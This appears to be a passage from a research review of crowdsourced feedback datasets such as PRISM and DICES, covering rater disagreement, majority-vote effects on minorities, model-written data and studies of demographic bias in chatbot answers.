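PRISM's participants came from the crowdwork platform Prolific and earned £9 an hour. After a survey about their background and values, they were asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they scored highest. Of the roughly 1,500 participants, 1,396 appear in the published conversations, so the rest apparently completed only the survey.

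These instructions changed what people talked about. Participants who had to choose a controversial topic brought up abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict more often, while those with a free choice tended toward recipes, travel and popular culture. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) avoids this effect by collecting conversations that people had already held for their own purposes. Crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete ChatGPT histories. However, crowdworkers may use ChatGPT differently from other people in their countries.

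### Disagreement in DICES and PRISM

The conversations in DICES come from people who tried to provoke the chatbot LaMDA into unsafe replies. The paper on that chatbot, *LaMDA* (2022), acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its own crowdworkers. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for a rater pool balanced by age and race or ethnicity, and had every rater judge all 350 conversations. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure".

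White raters were the most likely to give the same answer as the rest of their group, and multiracial raters were the least likely. Latine raters (Latinos and Latinas) had the highest inter-rater reliability, a measure of agreement that usually corrects for chance. Neither result shows which group found more conversations unsafe, since two groups could each agree perfectly and give opposite answers. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others and that a diverse pool of raters disagrees much more.

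The crowd also disagreed with the experts. In 30 percent of the conversations, an in-house safety expert chose "unsafe" and most crowd raters chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4 percent. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter definition than the crowd.

Quality control can also change the demographic balance of a rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Comparing their figures before and after shows that they removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The 19 may well have been careless, but identical labels could also come from a rater who sincerely considers every conversation acceptable.

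PRISM measured preferences rather than safety. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by score and compared the rankings across groups. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the ten best models. But people with different backgrounds rated answers differently even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

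Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose the model with the highest average score, then checked how well it suited everyone else. A group of 100 men tended to choose a model that suited the population less well than the one 100 representative people chose. A group of 100 White participants chose models that did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not White. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others picked at random.

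### How a majority vote erases a minority

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation and keep only the majority's label. Suppose 20 percent of users belong to a group that finds a certain reply insulting, and nobody else objects to it. A random panel of five will include nobody from the group 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The group will have a majority only 6 percent of the time, so the panel will label the reply "safe" the other 94 percent of the time.

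A larger panel makes the problem worse. DICES had 104 raters left after quality control. On a panel of that size, about 21 would object, and they would almost never win the vote. A representative sample therefore doesn't protect a minority if the ratings are then combined by majority vote.

Keeping the share of raters who objected helps, but a share of 20 percent could mean either that the objections came mainly from one group or that a fifth of the raters in every group clicked carelessly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of who gave each rating, which DICES and PRISM include.

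Average ratings can also hide a minority's preferences. Suppose 80 of 100 people give model X a score of 80 and the other 20 give it a 30, while all 100 give model Y a 68. X has the higher average, 70, although Y would suit the 20 far better.

### Arguments about diverse raters

Aroyo and colleagues call differences between raters "diversity" instead of "bias" because these differences may reflect experiences that a chatbot for the general public has to take into account. Labels can become biased when raters misjudge another group's speech, as the dialect bias in toxicity labels shows. Kirk and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that people who will live with a technology should have a say in it. They concede that this participation is limited, because the people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits.

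Having many people rate each conversation costs more. DICES raters typically took about two minutes per conversation, so 104 ratings take roughly three and a half hours of work, compared with ten minutes for five. PRISM was cheaper because each person rated different conversations. Participants earned £9 an hour and spent an average of 70 minutes each, so wages for the whole dataset came to roughly £15,000, which a company could easily afford. Aroyo and colleagues do not determine how few raters would be enough to capture the differences between groups.

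Small subgroups are harder to deal with because they have too few raters for reliable estimates. Dividing the 104 raters by five racial or ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders gives 30 combinations with an average of 3.5 people each. Even for the 13 multiracial raters as a whole, the margin of error is around 27 percentage points in either direction if about half of them object to a conversation.

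Recording disagreement also doesn't settle whose views to follow. A developer who follows the experts in DICES will block many replies that most raters would allow. In PRISM, some participants wanted an "anti-woke" assistant that argues back, while others wanted a neutral one. Kirk and colleagues question whether all such feedback is legitimate and recommend publishing the disagreements before combining them, which makes the choice between views visible.

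Personalization would give each user the kind of reply that similar people prefer, rather than giving all users a single answer. PRISM's profiles make this possible, but an assistant that adapts to a user's identity could change answers that ought to be the same for everyone.

### Machine-written conversations and machine judges

Crowdworkers and volunteers can now have a chatbot write their submissions. OpenAssistant contains 8,576 messages known to be synthetic, about 5 percent of the total. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that some volunteers used automation to enter more. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from submitting machine-written answers.

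Developers also openly use models in place of workers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept crowdworkers' choices as training data for helpfulness but used a model's feedback for harmlessness. In their 2025 survey of fairness datasets, Zhang and colleagues say that machine-written data offers scale and control but may lack the richness of natural language.

The available evidence suggests that using a model instead of crowdworkers to write conversations mostly replaces the workers' stereotypes with the model's own. Stereotypes appeared in GPT-4's sentences for the SNLI task and in model-written personas, as they did in the human-written versions. A dataset from one model also lacks the range of writing habits found in a crowd, as if one worker had written everything. No study seems to have trained the same chatbot on matched conversations from workers and from a model and compared the resulting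 stereotypes.

Having a second model check the text may not help much. In *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, Arronte Alvarez and Xie Fincham (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to rewrite 1,844 real conversations between English learners and an AI tutor so that each included one turn based on StereoSet. Two experts discarded 117 conversations in which the rewrite had gone wrong. Three other models then classified each remaining conversation as containing a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or neither.

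| Model | Correct, tutoring conversations (%) | Correct, StereoSet (%) | Average stated confidence when wrong about a conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3 | 67.7 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 66.7 | 91.2 |

Random guessing would score 33 percent. Claude missed 44 percent of the stereotyped conversations and recognized 18 percent of the anti-stereotyped ones. When asked to reconsider, the models changed their answers in 0.1 percent of cases. Some of the errors may be due to wrong labels, since some of StereoSet's items are questionable. All three models now have successors, but a developer who used one of them as the only check would have left many stereotypes in the data.

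### How assistants treat different users

Smith and Williams tested BlenderBot by changing the name in a greeting. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) later used a whole conversation as the clue to a user's identity. They placed each PRISM conversation before a new question, as if the same person had continued talking. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. Each called for a yes, a no or a number, and the answer should not have depended on the user's identity. The researchers tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

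In some of these areas, the models' answers differed between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the rules do not depend on gender. For the same symptoms, they were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. They recommended lower salaries to users who were not White, but the largest average salary gap was just over $400. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, which does not match the familiar pattern of disadvantage.

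Despite the study's title, these differences may not come from the way people talk. Some users may have stated their identity. PRISM's participants also chose their own subjects, and women discussed gender and LGBTQ issues more often than men did. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, and the comparison by ethnicity did not control for region, so differences between Black and White users could partly reflect where they lived. For the medical and legal tests, the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain, which probably made its answers easier to change. Still, the results show that an unrelated earlier conversation can change an assistant's answer to a factual question.

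Tests of voice assistants can vary the voice while keeping the words constant. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, had synthetic voices of different ages, genders and accents read the same requests, such as a job applicant's request to be hired. They measured the average difference between groups in the probability of a yes. The difference between young and elderly voices ranged from 12 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20 for GLM-4-Voice. The measure ignores direction, so a model that responds erratically to changes of voice would score as badly as one that always favors young voices.

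In a second experiment, two models reversed a rejection more often for elderly men than for young women when the speaker pushed back. The rates were 88 and 69 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 95 and 84 percent for GLM-4-Voice.

### Stereotyped roles in seven languages

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) had models write debates between a "modern-region expert" and a "stereotyped-region expert". Each prompt told the model to choose two groups from a list of five (Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans) and assign them to the two roles. GPT-4o wrote most of the 1,200 English prompts from a smaller set that the researchers had reviewed, and translated them into six other languages. Four models with safety training produced 100,800 debates.

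The table shows how often each model gave a group the stereotyped role in English.

| Model | Arabs, debates on terrorism (%) | Arabs, debates on religion (%) | Africans, debates on "backwardness" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | 97.7 | 58.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.5 | 96.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.7 | 94.8 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 99.2 | 99.8 | 40.4 |

The models almost never gave Western groups the stereotyped role, and the group they chose changed with the language. In Nigerian Pidgin, GPT-4o gave Africans the "backward" role 77 percent of the time, and DeepSeek did so 72 percent of the time. In debates on religion in Hindi, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped role to Indians 62 percent of the time, although in English it nearly always chose Arabs. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the shift in Pidgin, because the Pidgin prompts stayed closest to the original meaning in back-translation.

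However, the prompts call for a stereotyped group, so a model that had learned a stereotype without endorsing it would fill in the same name, as a person might. Saeed and colleagues reply that a model without preferences would choose each group about 20 percent of the time, but such a model would be ignoring the word "stereotyped". The 20 percent figure is also doubtful because South Asians received 0.0 percent in every result. This may be because the list also included Indians, and the two categories overlap.

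The stronger finding is that the models went on to write hateful arguments for these characters. In one debate, GPT-4o had an Arab expert say that women who defy tradition deserve their community's judgment. The study shows that safety training did not stop the models from writing such material on request, but not how often they would produce it without being asked for a stereotype.

### Fine-tuning for the worst-off group

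Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, try to reduce stereotypes during fine-tuning. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so common kinds of examples count most. Their method, RobustDebias, builds on distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the group that currently does worst:

θ* = argmin_θ max_g E_g[ loss(θ) ]

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, and E_g is the average over group *g*. Suppose the loss is 1 on 90 sentences about gender and 3 on 10 sentences about religion. Robust training concentrates on the religion sentences, even though the overall average loss of 1.2 looks good.

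RobustDebias uses an autoencoder to sort sentences into groups, giving rarer kinds of bias more weight, and then trains on the sentences with the highest losses in each group. Gandhi and colleagues applied it to BERT and three related models, which learn to fill in hidden words. They trained the models on sentences from HolisticBias, such as a question about middle-aged dads with "dads" hidden, and tested them on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50.

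| Model | Stereotype score, ordinary fine-tuning | Stereotype score, RobustDebias | Language modeling score, ordinary fine-tuning | Language modeling score, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 | 52.25 | 83.78 | 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 54.91 | 89.12 | 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 53.78 | 85.63 | 87.61 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 55.92 | 87.63 | 87.69 |

Stereotyping fell in all four models without making them worse at language modeling. An earlier robust method had already lowered BERT's score to 53.32, so the general approach accounts for most of the gain. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version only once, which makes small differences unreliable. They say the method needs no predefined word lists, but it requires each sentence to be labeled with the kind of bias it concerns, and those labels come from HolisticBias's own list of descriptors.

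None of the four models is a chatbot, and the BlenderBot experiments show that StereoSet scores may not reflect what a model writes in conversation.

The same principle could apply to ratings. In the example with models X and Y, a developer who looks at the least satisfied group would choose Y over X, because that group scored Y at 68 and X at 30. But this rule would give every small group something close to a veto, including a group whose low scores come from a few careless raters.

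### Which results come from crowdsourced data

Bai and colleagues provide the clearest link between crowdworkers' choices and an assistant's treatment of groups, because they compared models before and after RLHF. RLHF made the models' language more positive about all the racial and religious groups tested without removing the bias. The improvement must come from this training, but the remaining bias could come from the web text, the workers' choices or both.

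In PRISM's simulation, the differences come from the raters, since changing who chose changed the result. But the raters chose among finished models, so the simulation does not show what an assistant would learn from their ratings.

PRISM supplied the test conversations in Kearney and colleagues' study, not the training data, so the biases they found cannot be attributed to it. Like the studies of voices and debates, theirs tested finished models trained on several kinds of data, and it cannot separate their effects. Saeed and colleagues blame safety training done mainly in English. To support this, they would have to run the same prompts on versions of the models from before that training.

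A direct test would train two copies of an assistant on the same replies, each with a different group's ratings, and compare how the copies treat different users. DICES has suitable ratings because every rater judged every conversation, but its 350 conversations are far too few to train an assistant. PRISM has more conversations, but its participants rarely rated the same reply.
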